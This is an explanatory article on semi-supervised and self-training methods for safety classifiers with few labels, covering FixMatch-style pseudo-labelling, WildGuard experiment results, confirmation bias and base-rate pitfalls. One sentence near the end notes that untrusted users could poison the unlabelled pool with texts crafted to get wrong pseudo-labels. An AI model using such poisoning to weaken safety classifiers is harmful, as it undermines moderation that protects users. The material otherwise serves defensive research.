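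Loog, Krijthe and Jensen (2015), in *On Measuring and Quantifying Performance*, compared self-training with training on the labelled examples alone, using eight small two-class datasets and up to 2,048 unlabelled examples. They trained one classifier, which assigns each example to the class with the nearer mean, on four or ten labelled examples, and another, linear discriminant analysis, on 100. Self-training reduced the overall error on only one dataset, with four labels, and they did not find that reduction very convincing. However, with four labels, self-training improved the likelihood of the test data on all eight datasets.

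Loog proposed a more cautious method. For each candidate θ, it finds the labelling of the pool that gives θ the smallest gain in likelihood over the seed-only estimate, then chooses the θ for which this worst-case gain is largest. The seed-only estimate is itself a candidate, with a gain of zero, so the chosen θ never makes the training data with their true labels less likely than the seed-only estimate does. This guarantee covers only likelihood, and Loog and colleagues think a similar one for the error rate is impossible without strict conditions on the data.

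### When a few labels are enough

Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover proved the best-known positive result in 1995, which Singh, Nowak and Zhu summarise in *Unlabeled data*. If the pool is a mixture of one distribution per class, and the mixture is identifiable (only one set of component distributions could have produced it), the error can fall exponentially with the number of labelled examples.

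With an unlimited pool, the developer would then know both distributions exactly and would need labels only to find out which one is harmful. If each label points to the right answer 90% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 0.9% of the time with five labels and 0.03% of the time with 11. Some error would remain if the two distributions overlap, but no classifier could avoid it.

Mixtures of Gaussians are identifiable, but mixtures of uniform distributions are not. A uniform distribution between 0 and 1 could be two equal blocks that meet at 0.5, or a small block and a large one that meet at 0.2, and more unlabelled data would not show which. Even when a mixture is identifiable, the developer must choose a family of distributions that contains the true ones, an assumption that failed on the Reuters stories.

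*Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for self-training with a linear classifier. The number of labels self-training needs grows with the number of features, but not with the accuracy the developer wants, because unlabelled examples supply the remaining precision. The proof assumes two classes of equal size, each spread evenly in all directions around its mean, and a first classifier whose error is below a fixed limit. For Gaussian classes and the usual logistic loss, that limit works out at less than 0.1%. Such limits are often much stricter than practice requires, but the developer's pool is also far from meeting the equal-size assumption, since only 1% of its prompts are harmful.

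### The cluster assumption

A fine-tuned language model or a probe does not model how texts arise, so the theorem of Cozman and colleagues does not apply to it directly. It needs some other assumption linking the pool to the labels. The most common is the cluster assumption, that examples in the same cluster share a label. The closely related low-density assumption is that the boundary between classes lies where there are few examples.

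In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), Ben-David, Lu and Pál asked how much the pool can help without any such assumption. In their simplest case, each example is a single number, and examples on one side of an unknown threshold are positive. If the pool's distribution is smooth, knowing it perfectly reduces the number of labels needed by at most about half, compared with a method that ignores the pool.

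The proof relies on replacing each number with its percentile in the pool. This makes every smooth distribution uniform, which removes any clusters and gaps, but the task is still to find a threshold. A pool with two clusters is therefore no easier in the worst case than a pool with none, unless the developer has reason to believe that the threshold lies in the gap. Ben-David and colleagues also found at most a constant-factor saving for noisy labels and for classes made up of several intervals, and they conjectured that this holds generally.

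They then showed that the low-density assumption can mislead even when each class is a single cluster. With two Gaussian classes of equal size, means at 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is at 1, which is also the densest point in the pool. In a second example, one class has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The best threshold has an error rate of about 8.5%, while a threshold at the least dense point between the classes has an error rate of about 10.7%. (The published figures, 0.17 and 0.21, add the error rates of the two classes.) In a third example, using the least dense point doubles the error rate.

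A low base rate of harmful examples can remove the gap between the classes. For example, two equal-sized Gaussian classes with a standard deviation of 1 and means 4 apart have a clear density minimum halfway between them. If only 1% of the examples are harmful, the density falls steadily from the harmless mean through the harmful one, because the tail of the harmless class fills the gap. A method that looks for a minimum will then not find the harmful class.

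### How many unlabelled examples it takes

Singh and colleagues assume that clusters have sharp edges and that the quantity to predict varies smoothly within each cluster. Under these assumptions, whether the unlabelled data helps depends on how large the gap between clusters is relative to the typical distance between neighbouring examples.

| Position of the clusters | Does the pool help? | Reason |
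|---|---|---|
| Gap wider than the spacing of the labelled examples | No | The labelled examples already reveal the clusters |
| Gap narrower than that, but wider than the spacing of the pool | Yes | Only the pool reveals the clusters |
| Gap or overlap smaller than the spacing of the pool | No | Even the pool does not reveal them |
| Overlap larger than the spacing of the pool | Yes | The pool reveals where the density changes |

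With n examples and d features, the spacing is roughly n^(−1/d) on a scale where each feature runs from 0 to 1. For 200 labels and 100,000 pool prompts, leaving out constants and logarithms, the middle range for the gap is:

- 0.003 to 0.07 with 2 features
- 0.32 to 0.59 with 10 features
- 0.89 to 0.95 with 100 features

With many features, having 500 times as many examples brings neighbours only slightly closer together. The results in the table also require a pool much larger than n^(2d), where n is the number of labels and d is the number of features. For 200 labels and two features, n^(2d) is 1.6 billion. These are worst-case figures, and text representations usually vary in far fewer directions than they have features. Still, the size of the pool alone is a poor guide to how much it will help.

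### The direction of cause and effect

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) examines whether, given the process that produces the data, the distribution of inputs, P(X), contains information about the probability of each label given an input, P(Y | X). This matters because the unlabelled pool provides information about P(X), while the classifier needs P(Y | X).

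If a cause and the mechanism that turns it into an effect are independent, knowing one provides no information about the other. When X causes Y, the mechanism is P(Y | X). Under this assumption, a better estimate of P(X) cannot improve the classifier, so semi-supervised learning is pointless.

If the label Y causes the input X, the mechanism is P(X | Y). For example, someone who intends to write a 7 produces an image of a 7. The pool contains images of all ten digits, so P(X) is a mixture of their distributions. P(X) and P(Y | X) are connected because both depend on P(Y) and P(X | Y). The cluster assumption is one way to use this connection, since images can form clusters that correspond to digits.

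In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021), Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues applied the argument to language. In summarisation, parsing and tagging, the text exists first and people produce the output from it, so the input causes the output. In sentiment classification of reviews, the writer's opinion comes first and causes the text. Jin and colleagues expected unlabelled data to help more often in tasks like this, where the output causes the input. They reviewed more than 100 published results on semi-supervised learning and found them consistent with this.

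The review compares tasks that also differ in their models, seed sizes and difficulty, so it cannot isolate the effect of causal direction. The rule also has exceptions. It classes tagging as unfavourable, yet EM improved Merialdo's tagger when he had few tagged sentences. The independence of cause and mechanism is also an approximation. Jin and colleagues give the example of a teacher who adjusts a question to the pupils who will answer it.

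### Labels under a policy

Policy labels appear to belong to the group in which unlabelled data help least, but this is an inference, because neither paper discusses safety policies. An annotator reads a prompt and then judges it against a rule, so the prompt causes the label. Jin and colleagues classify a similar task in this way. If people read a text and annotate its writer's intention, the text causes the label, but if the writer states an intention before writing the text, the intention causes the text.

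In the running example, the developer's logs were the same the day before the new rule as the day after, so they can't contain information about a choice the developer hadn't yet made. If the developer changes the rule again, the labels will change even though the old prompts stay the same.

However, a user's intention also causes the prompt. If the rule forbids help with hacking, and people who want such help write in recognisable ways, the annotator's label will usually match the intention that shaped the text, and the pool may contain a useful cluster. This is less likely if the rule allows general explanations of an attack but forbids working instructions. Similar users write both kinds of prompt with similar vocabulary, so the policy's boundary splits a cluster. The pool can still help identify the topic's vocabulary, but finding the boundary requires labels. Many policies contain rules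 of both kinds, so using the pool may make a classifier more accurate on one rule and less accurate on another.

More favourably, the same argument implies that if the text causes the label, the rule linking them stays the same when the mix of prompts changes (distribution shift). A classifier that had learned the rule well could keep using it on new traffic, although one trained on 200 prompts may have learned it only for prompts like those.

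### Conditions to check

Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, wrote that the conditions under which unlabelled data help "are not fully understood yet". The results above nevertheless suggest several checks that a developer can make before relying on the pool:

- Train on 50, 100 and 200 labels and compare the results on held-out labels. If performance is still rising steeply, there is variance for the pool to reduce. If it has levelled off, the pool has less to offer and its bias matters more.
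- Cluster the seed and the pool together and look at the labelled examples in each cluster. Clusters with mixed labels violate the cluster assumption.
- Read a random sample of pool texts from the cluster with the most harmful seed examples. If most are harmless, the cluster represents a topic rather than a violation.
- Compare the share of the pool that the trained model marks as harmful with the share in a random sample labelled by people. A large difference suggests that the model's classes have drifted.
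- Read pool texts that score close to the decision threshold. If there are many of them and small changes of wording decide the label, the boundary runs through a dense region.
- Find out whether the label records something that existed before the text, such as the writer's stated purpose, or a later judgement under a rule. In the second case, expect less from the pool, especially if the rule divides a single topic.

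## Self-training and consistency training of safety classifiers

Most current self-training methods for neural networks add consistency training, which trains a model to give the same answer for an example and an altered copy of it. If someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning, its label should stay the same, whatever that label is. These methods rely on the cluster assumption, because training on altered copies spreads a label only to similar texts.

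### FixMatch

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined pseudo-labels and consistency training in a simple method for images, which other researchers then applied to text. Each training step uses a batch of labelled examples and a larger batch from the pool. For each pool example, the method has three steps:

1. Alter the example lightly and have the model predict its class.
2. If the probability of the most likely class reaches the confidence threshold, keep that class as the pseudo-label. Otherwise ignore the example for now.
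3. Alter the original example heavily and train the model to predict the pseudo-label for this copy.

Flipping a photograph or shifting it slightly is a light alteration, and strongly distorting it is a heavy one. Text has no obvious equivalent of a flip. *MultiMatch* (Sirbu, Popovici and colleagues, 2025) leaves the text unchanged in step 1 and uses back-translation in step 3, machine-translating the text into another language and back.

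The loss has one part for the seed and one for the pool:

loss = L<sub>seed</sub> + w × L<sub>pool</sub>

L<sub>seed</sub> = −(1/B) Σ log P(y | a(x))

L<sub>pool</sub> = −(1/M) Σ 1[max P(· | a(u)) ≥ κ] × log P(ŷ | A(u))

The batch has B labelled examples x with labels y, and M pool examples u with pseudo-labels ŷ. The light alteration is a, the heavy one is A, and κ is the confidence threshold. The bracket equals 1 if the prediction's confidence reaches κ and 0 otherwise. Sohn and colleagues set κ to 0.95, w to 1, B to 64 and M to 448.

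The table shows the calculation for three prompts from the developer's pool.

| Prompt | P(harmful), light alteration | Pseudo-label | P(harmful), heavy alteration | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | harmful | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.80 | none | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0.02 | harmless | 0.10 | 0.11 |

L<sub>pool</sub> is 0.21, the average loss over all three prompts. The average includes prompt B even though it adds no loss, so the pool has little influence early in training, when few predictions reach the threshold. Its influence grows as the model becomes more confident.

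The altered copies greatly reduce error. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, Sohn and colleagues measured an error rate of about 50% for plain pseudo-labelling with 250 labels and about 5% for FixMatch. When they replaced the heavy alteration with a light one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. Training diverged when they used a heavy alteration in step 1, and the model overfitted its own guesses when they used none, which is the usual choice for text. A low confidence threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points even though it let the model use more of the pool, so the quality of the pseudo-labels mattered more than their number.

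The choice of labelled examples also mattered. With one labelled photograph per class, median accuracy was 78% when the photographs were highly typical of their classes. When they were outliers, accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. A developer who labels mostly borderline prompts, perhaps because they are the most informative for a written policy, may therefore give self-training a poor starting point.

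### MarginMatch and MultiMatch

FixMatch uses only the model's current confidence to select pseudo-labels. *MarginMatch* (Sosea and Caragea, 2023) also tests whether the prediction has been stable over training. It uses the pseudo-margin, which is the model's raw score for the pseudo-label minus its highest raw score for any other class. With two classes, a confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a margin of 2.94.

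Suppose the margins in favour of "harmful" for one prompt were −2, −1, 1, 2 and 4 over five rounds. The last margin corresponds to a confidence of 0.98, so FixMatch would keep the pseudo-label. The average margin is 0.8, so MarginMatch would discard the pseudo-label with a cut-off of 2.

Sosea and Caragea set the cut-off by assigning 5% of the pool to a made-up extra class. These labels are certainly wrong, so their margins show how the model behaves on wrong labels. A pseudo-label passes the cut-off only if its average margin is higher than those of 95% of these wrong labels.

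MultiMatch gives the classifier three output layers, or heads, on top of one shared language model. Each head learns from the pseudo-labels of the other two, under these rules:

- If the other two heads agree and both have stable predictions, the example has a weight of 1.
- If only one of them has a stable prediction, the example takes that head's label and a weight of 3, because it is probably difficult but informative.
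- If neither is stable, or if both are stable but disagree, the example has a weight of 0.

At least one of the two heads must also be confident in its current prediction. The extra heads add only about 1% to the 110 million parameters of the model that Sirbu and colleagues used.

Both methods filter out mistakes where the model's predictions vary, but they are less useful against systematic error. If the model has learned from the seed that "exploit" indicates a harmful prompt, it will consistently misclassify harmless programming questions containing that word, and all three heads will probably make the same mistake because they share the same language model and seed.

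### Results on general text

Sirbu and colleagues compared these methods on standard text datasets with the same number of examples in each class. The table gives some of their error rates, averaged over three runs.

| Collection and number of labels | Seed-only | FixMatch | MarginMatch | MultiMatch | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, 20 | 20.3% | 7.7% | 7.2% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
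| AG News, 40 | 15.1% | 30.2% | 10.7% | 11.1% | 5.8% |
| AG News, 200 | 14.3% | 11.7% | 11.0% | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| Yelp reviews, 250 | 51.2% | 46.5% | 42.9% | 42.2% | 32.0% |

On film reviews, training on 20 labels and the unlabelled pool came close to the result of training on all the labels. Film reviews are a favourable case because there are only two classes, equal in size, and the reviewer's opinion shapes the whole text. On AG News with 40 labels, FixMatch had twice the error rate of the baseline trained only on the labelled seed, while MarginMatch and MultiMatch had error rates about a quarter or more below the baseline. Whether the unlabelled pool helps can therefore depend on how well the method filters pseudo-labels.

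### The WildGuard experiments

Dinută and colleagues tested FixMatch, MarginMatch and MultiMatch on safety classification. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, the 180-million-parameter model used for the seed-only scores quoted earlier, after finding that BERT-base and a version of BERT trained on toxic posts did worse. The labeled seed was 200 or 2,000 examples from the training set of WildGuardMix, a dataset for training moderation tools, and the rest of that training set was the unlabeled pool.

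They also compared two kinds of heavy alteration. One was back-translation through Russian, German, French and Romanian. For the other, they asked two small language models without safety restrictions to find potentially harmful phrases in a text, replace them with phrases of the same intent and lightly reword the rest. This was meant to preserve the short fragment that often makes a prompt harmful.

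The results below are F1 scores on the harmful class for prompts. "BT" stands for back-translation and "LLM" for alterations by the language models. Neither OAIMod, which comes from the moderation work of Markov and colleagues, nor Aegis 2.0, a separate dataset of conversations between people and language models, was used for training.

| Method | WildGuard, 200 labels | OAIMod, 200 | Aegis 2.0, 200 | WildGuard, 2,000 labels | OAIMod, 2,000 | Aegis 2.0, 2,000 |
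|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-only | 0.748 | 0.531 | 0.642 | 0.828 | 0.659 | 0.769 |
| FixMatch, BT | 0.746 | 0.544 | 0.546 | 0.846 | 0.628 | 0.749 |
| MarginMatch, BT | 0.767 | 0.518 | 0.570 | 0.836 | 0.627 | 0.725 |
| MultiMatch, BT | 0.780 | 0.547 | 0.571 | 0.840 | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| FixMatch, LLM | 0.783 | 0.544 | 0.670 | 0.854 | 0.595 | 0.776 |
| MarginMatch, LLM | 0.783 | 0.583 | 0.670 | 0.855 | 0.579 | 0.762 |
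| MultiMatch, LLM | 0.795 | 0.589 | 0.672 | 0.856 | 0.585 | 0.776 |

With 200 labels, the best method raised F1 on WildGuard from 0.748 to 0.795, which closes almost two-fifths of the gap to training on all the labels (0.870). The alterations by language models improved the result on all three test sets, but back-translation cut F1 on Aegis 2.0 from 0.642 to between 0.546 and 0.571. Dinută and colleagues found that back-translation often changed a text too little or, especially through Russian, changed its meaning completely. If the translation loses the harmful fragment, the copy still keeps the pseudo-label "harmful", so the model learns from a wrong label even if its original prediction was right.

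With 2,000 labels, the gain on WildGuard was at most 0.028. On OAIMod, the seed-only baseline (0.659) beat every semi-supervised run, and the alterations that worked best on WildGuard did worst. Training on the 2,000 labels alone (0.828) also beat every method that used 200 labels and the unlabelled pool, so another 1,800 human labels helped more than the remaining 77,000 or so unlabelled prompts.

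The results for responses were less regular. XSTest is a test for exaggerated caution in language models.

| Method | WildGuard, 200 labels | XSTest, 200 | Aegis 2.0, 200 | WildGuard, 2,000 labels | XSTest, 2,000 | Aegis 2.0, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-only | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.566 | 0.689 | 0.641 | 0.632 |
| FixMatch, BT | 0.610 | 0.630 | 0.640 | 0.693 | 0.550 | 0.621 |
| MarginMatch, BT | 0.611 | 0.482 | 0.547 | 0.686 | 0.533 | 0.515 |
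| MultiMatch, BT | 0.611 | 0.577 | 0.544 | 0.709 | 0.557 | 0.621 |
| FixMatch, LLM | 0.604 | 0.591 | 0.571 | 0.700 | 0.595 | 0.636 |
| MarginMatch, LLM | 0.588 | 0.469 | 0.505 | 0.691 | 0.572 | 0.641 |
| MultiMatch, LLM | 0.607 | 0.563 | 0.538 | 0.704 | 0.672 | 0.683 |

With 200 labelled responses, FixMatch with back-translation performed best on the two outside test sets, but with 2,000 it fell below the seed-only baseline on both. MultiMatch with language-model alterations showed the opposite pattern. Dinută and colleagues suggest that their small language models sometimes paraphrased the texts poorly, and that this did more damage when there were few labels.

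Across both tables, the semi-supervised runs scored below the seed-only baseline in 2 of 24 comparisons on WildGuard, but in 28 of 48 on the other test sets. With 2,000 labels, they scored below it in 18 of 24 comparisons outside WildGuard. The pool came from the same dataset as the seed, so the model mostly learned more about text like WildGuard's. Dinută and colleagues recommend drawing the pool from several sources, and suspect that their model was too small to generalise well.

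Several features of the setup make the gains look larger or more certain than a developer should expect:

- Dinută and colleagues chose equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples for the seed, which was easy because they already had labels for the whole training set. A developer would have to search for the harmful ones.
- About 85% of WildGuard's training set is itself AI-generated, according to Dinută and colleagues. Real chat logs are messier and contain far fewer harmful prompts.
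- The best of six methods on a test set is partly a matter of luck. The published averages over three draws of the seed come without a measure of spread, so a difference such as 0.776 against 0.769 may be chance.
- The data included 8,557 labelled prompts for validation. A developer with 200 labels has nothing comparable for choosing between methods.
- The language models that altered the texts had to recognise harmful phrases, so some of the gain may come from their knowledge and not from the pool.
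- The baseline is ordinary fine-tuning, and stronger seed-only methods might leave less to gain.

Dinută and colleagues knew of no other study of semi-supervised learning for this task. Studies of related tasks have had similarly mixed results. *Who Shapes Brazil's Vaccine Debate?* (2026) used self-training to classify the stance of YouTube comments, with few labels and classes of very unequal size. Keeping only confident pseudo-labels improved results overall and for the rarer classes, although according to the paper, careless selection can amplify errors and favour the largest class. *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (2026) found that small semi-supervised models classified posts about disasters better than zero-shot GPT-4o for only some of the events.

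In 2020, d'Sa and colleagues tried label propagation on hate speech, passing labels from labelled texts to similar unlabelled ones. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) reports that this helped when labels were extremely scarce, but that the gain shrank as labels became more plentiful.

### Confirmation bias

A self-trained model learns from its own predictions, including the wrong ones. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, call the result confirmation bias. The model fits its wrong pseudo-labels, becomes more confident in them and is then harder to correct. The same can happen to a reward model trained on its own predictions of which response is better.

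Suppose prompt A in the FixMatch example is actually harmless. A human label would give a loss of −log 0.03 = 3.5 on the lightly altered text and push the model strongly towards "harmless". The pseudo-label instead gives a loss of 0.51 on the heavily altered copy and pushes the model towards "harmful". This makes the model more likely to assign a confident wrong label to similar wording. Consistency training can therefore make confirmation bias worse, as *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning* (2023) points out. It does so by extending each mistake to altered versions of the example.

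Pseudo-labelling is much less accurate with fewer human labels. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Arazo and colleagues reduced its error rate from 11.4% to 7.2% by adding mixup, which makes the model less overconfident by training it on weighted blends of two examples and their labels. With 500 labels, the error rate was 32.1% even with mixup. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias was worse with fewer labels, and that correct pseudo-labels helped most early in training. At that stage, the model makes more mistakes and has fewer correct examples to offset them.

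Theory partly explains when self-training can recover from its early mistakes. Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, derived a formula for the accuracy of a linear classifier on two equal-sized Gaussian classes. In one of their settings, with 400 features and 20 labels, the formula gives 65% accuracy before self-training and 72% after one round on 400 unlabelled examples, or 73% if the classifier rejects its least confident predictions. With fewer than about 110 unlabelled examples, the round lowers accuracy, because this version of self-training discards the labelled examples after using them to build the first classifier. Oymak and Gulcu also show that repeated rounds can stop at a classifier that is better than the first but not the best available.

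### Pseudo-labels at a 1% base rate

Most pseudo-labels can be correct even when most of the "harmful" ones are wrong. The classifier in the earlier base-rate example, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, flags 900 harmful and 4,950 harmless prompts in the developer's pool. If the developer uses all its predictions as pseudo-labels, 95% are correct overall, but this includes about 15% of the "harmful" labels and 99.9% of the "harmless" ones.

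Despite the overall figure of 95%, about 85% of the examples that would teach the model what "harmful" means are harmless. If these errors were spread randomly over all harmless prompts, they would do limited damage, because 95% of the harmless prompts on any topic would still be labeled correctly. In practice, a classifier's false alarms cluster around certain topics. If 4,000 of them were programming questions, the "harmful" training examples would contain more than four such questions for every real violation, and the next model would probably flag even more programming questions.

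A confidence threshold removes some of these errors. If 60% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones scored above 0.95 for "harmful", 600 of the 1,590 remaining pseudo-labels, or 38%, would be right. This is much better than 15%, but most of the labels would still be wrong.

The threshold does not guarantee 95% accuracy because the model's scores reflect the seed it learned from, in which half of the prompts were harmful. By Bayes' rule, lowering the base rate from 50% to 1% divides the odds that a prompt with a given score is harmful by 99. The table assumes that the scores are accurate on balanced data and that each class looks the same in the seed and the pool.

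| Score from a model trained on the balanced seed | Probability that the pool prompt is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.9995 | 95% |

Neural networks are often overconfident, so the true probabilities may be lower still.

Drawing the seed at random from the pool would avoid the mismatch, but 200 random prompts would contain only about two harmful ones. Sirbu and colleagues tested a similar situation with film reviews, using 1,000 labelled reviews of one class, 10 of the other and a pool with the same 100:1 ratio. All five methods, including FixMatch, MarginMatch and MultiMatch, had error rates between 49% and 50%, which is what a classifier would get on a balanced test set by assigning every review to the larger class. With an extra output layer trained with equal weight on both classes, the lowest error rate was still 45%. The comparison has no seed-only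 baseline, so the pool may not have caused the failure, but it did not prevent it.

### Remedies and the information they require

The most direct remedy is to correct the scores for the base rate by dividing the odds by 99 before applying the confidence threshold. To do this, the developer must know the base rate. If people label 1,000 random prompts and find 10 harmful ones, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. Over that range, the uncorrected score equivalent to a 95% probability of harm varies from 0.9997 to 0.9990. The estimate also takes five times as many labels as the seed contains. After the correction, few harmful prompts are likely to pass the threshold, so the pool will mostly supply harmless examples. These can still reduce false alarms, but they teach the model little about new kinds of violation.

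Other methods adjust the model's predictions until each class has its expected share, so they depend on that expectation being right. Arazo and colleagues add a penalty to the loss when the average predictions differ from equal shares for all classes. On the developer's pool, a perfect classifier would receive a penalty of 1.61, while one that marked half of the prompts as harmful would receive none. Sohn and colleagues tested a similar adjustment that takes the expected shares from the seed. It lowered the error rate on 100 classes of photographs from almost 50% to about 40%, but those classes were of equal size in both the seed and the pool. With the developer's balanced seed, it would push the model towards marking 50,000 prompts as harmful instead of 1,000. *Calibrating Pseudo-Labeling with Class Distribution for Semi-supervised Text Classification* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025)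 addresses this mismatch by estimating the class shares and using them to limit pseudo-labels for the larger classes.

MarginMatch and MultiMatch use a separate confidence threshold for each class, estimated from the model's own predictions. MarginMatch multiplies a base threshold of 0.95 by the ratio of the class's confident predictions to those for the most common class. If a model confidently marked 5,850 prompts as harmful and 94,150 as harmless, the threshold for "harmful" would be 0.95 × 5,850 / 94,150 ≈ 0.06. With two classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least 0.5, so this threshold would exclude nothing. Only the test of average margins would then filter the "harmful" labels, which need filtering most.

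Such thresholds suit a model that doesn't predict the rare class often enough. This was the case in the 100:1 experiments, where Sirbu and colleagues credit the thresholds with part of MultiMatch's advantage over other methods. But the developer's balanced seed produces a model that predicts the rare class too often. A fixed and much higher threshold for "harmful" would be safer, but the developer needs human labels to set it.

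The developer can give the human labels more influence without knowing anything about the pool. Arazo and colleagues reserve a minimum number of places in each batch for labelled examples, which further reduced confirmation bias in their experiments. Without this rule, only about one in five random batches of 100 from the developer's data would contain a labelled prompt. If the developer reserves 16 places per batch, each labelled prompt appears about 95 times in one pass over the pool, so the model may memorise the labelled set.

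Alterations also need checking, which a developer can do by reading a few hundred altered prompts and counting how many would have a different label under the policy. This check is especially important for a rule that allows general explanations but forbids working instructions, because a paraphrase that drops one technical detail can turn a violation into a permitted text. If the pool contains messages from untrusted users, they can also tamper with it, for instance by sending many texts designed to get wrong pseudo-labels.

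Having people review the "harmful" pseudo-labels is often a better use of time than building a more elaborate filter. At 15.4% precision, the developer would need to read about 650 flagged prompts to find 100 violations, compared with 10,000 random prompts. The roughly 550 false alarms, once labelled harmless, become examples of the kind that the classifier gets wrong. *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning* also proposes human labels for selected examples as a remedy. Reviewing flagged prompts can't find the 100 violations that the classifier missed, so the developer should also read some prompts with low scores.

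## Training a pretrained model on the seed alone

The WildGuard experiments compared semi-supervised training with ordinary fine-tuning on the seed. Fine-tuning is one of several ways to train a pretrained model on 200 labels, and a better one would raise the baseline that semi-supervised training has to beat.

Pretraining is a way of learning from unlabelled text. A language model learns to predict missing or following words in a very large collection of text, and so it also learns which words occur together. The naive Bayes classifier of Nigam and colleagues needed a pool of web pages to connect "lecture" with "homework", but a pretrained model has learned this connection before it is trained on any labels. It can still learn from the developer's pool what is particular to the service, such as slang newer than the model or the mix of topics in the logs.

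### Ways to train on the seed

The main methods differ in how many numbers they fit to the labels:

- Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. It is the most flexible method, but with few labels it can damage what the model learned in pretraining.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights and adds a small correction. In place of a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix W, the model uses W + BA, where B is 1,000 × 4 and A is 4 × 1,000. Training then sets 8,000 numbers instead of a million.
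- Prompt tuning learns a few vectors that the model reads before each text, as if they were extra words. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, fitted about 50,000 numbers in this way for PaLM, a Google language model with 62 billion weights.
- A linear probe leaves the model alone and fits one weight for each activation in a chosen layer. With h for the activations, θ for the weights and b for a constant, P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ·h + b))). For a small Qwen model with 896 activations per layer, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, fitted 897 numbers.
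- Placing the examples in the prompt fits nothing. The developer shows a language model some labelled examples and asks it to label a new text. The model has to reread the examples every time, and the result can depend heavily on which ones the developer picks.

Even a probe, with 897 parameters, has more parameters than the developer's 200 labeled prompts. It can almost always separate those prompts perfectly, even when the labels are random, so a perfect score on the seed doesn't show that it will classify new prompts correctly. To reduce overfitting, training includes a penalty on large weights.

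### Weak baselines and large validation sets

Studies of semi-supervised learning have often put less work into the baseline than into the new method. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) corrected for this by running 1,000 tuning trials for every method, including the seed-only baseline. An earlier study of one semi-supervised method had reported that using the pool cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from 34.9% to 12.4%. With equal tuning, the same method cut it from 20.3% to 16.4%, so the gain fell from 22.5 percentage points to 3.9.

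Oliver and colleagues also tried stronger ways to use the 4,000 labels:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Seed-only, standard network | 20.3% |
| Pseudo-labels, same network | 17.8% |
| Best semi-supervised method, same network | 13.1% |
| Seed-only, larger network with stronger regularisation | 13.4% |
| Seed-only, standard network pretrained on ImageNet | 12.1% |
| The same, without ImageNet classes similar to CIFAR-10's | 12.9% |

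Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, improved the classifier more than adding 41,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-10 itself. The result for the larger network is less conclusive, since semi-supervised training might also have improved with a larger network. Pretraining also has to suit the task. On photographs of house numbers, with 1,000 labels, adding unlabelled images cut the error rate from 12.8% to 5.4%, while pretraining on ImageNet gave no convincing results.

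The ranking on CIFAR-10 did not last, because FixMatch later did better with far fewer labels. But the problem with validation data is still common. Researchers usually make a semi-supervised dataset by hiding most of the training labels in an existing one, but they keep its full validation set for choosing settings. For the house numbers, this leaves about 7,000 labelled validation images and 1,000 labelled training images, whereas a developer with 8,000 labels would train on most of them.

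A large validation set favours semi-supervised methods in particular, since they have more settings to choose, such as the confidence threshold and the weight of the pool. Oliver and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate how many labels a reliable choice requires. If n is the number of validation examples and p the largest acceptable error in the measured accuracy, then

P(error < p) > 1 − 2 exp(−2np²)

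Estimating accuracy to within 1 point (p = 0.01) with 95% confidence requires about 18,400 validation labels (n). If the developer used all 200 labels for validation, the same formula would guarantee the estimate only to within 9.6 points. The formula is cautious, but validation sets a tenth the size of the labelled training set were also too small in practice to tell the methods apart. The WildGuard experiments also relied on a large validation set.

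### Comparisons on pretrained models

Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, avoided the problem by choosing settings without using labels. They scored each candidate model on unlabelled images using seven measures, such as how cleanly its features formed clusters, and chose the model with the best average rank. On average, this choice fell 2.6 points short of the best available setting, compared with 8.9 points for a random choice.

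They fine-tuned two pretrained image models, CLIP and DINOv2, on six datasets with two seed sizes each. The seeds ranged from 20 to 2,382 labels. The table gives the average accuracy over the 12 settings when every method used LoRA.

| Method | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-only | 55.7% | 56.0% |
| FixMatch | 53.7% | 47.6% |
| FlexMatch | 56.2% | 48.6% |
| SoftMatch | 59.7% | 50.2% |
| FineSSL | 53.9% | 49.8% |
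| Self-training with one model's labels | 54.7% | 52.9% |
| Self-training with four models' labels | 60.5% | 61.2% |

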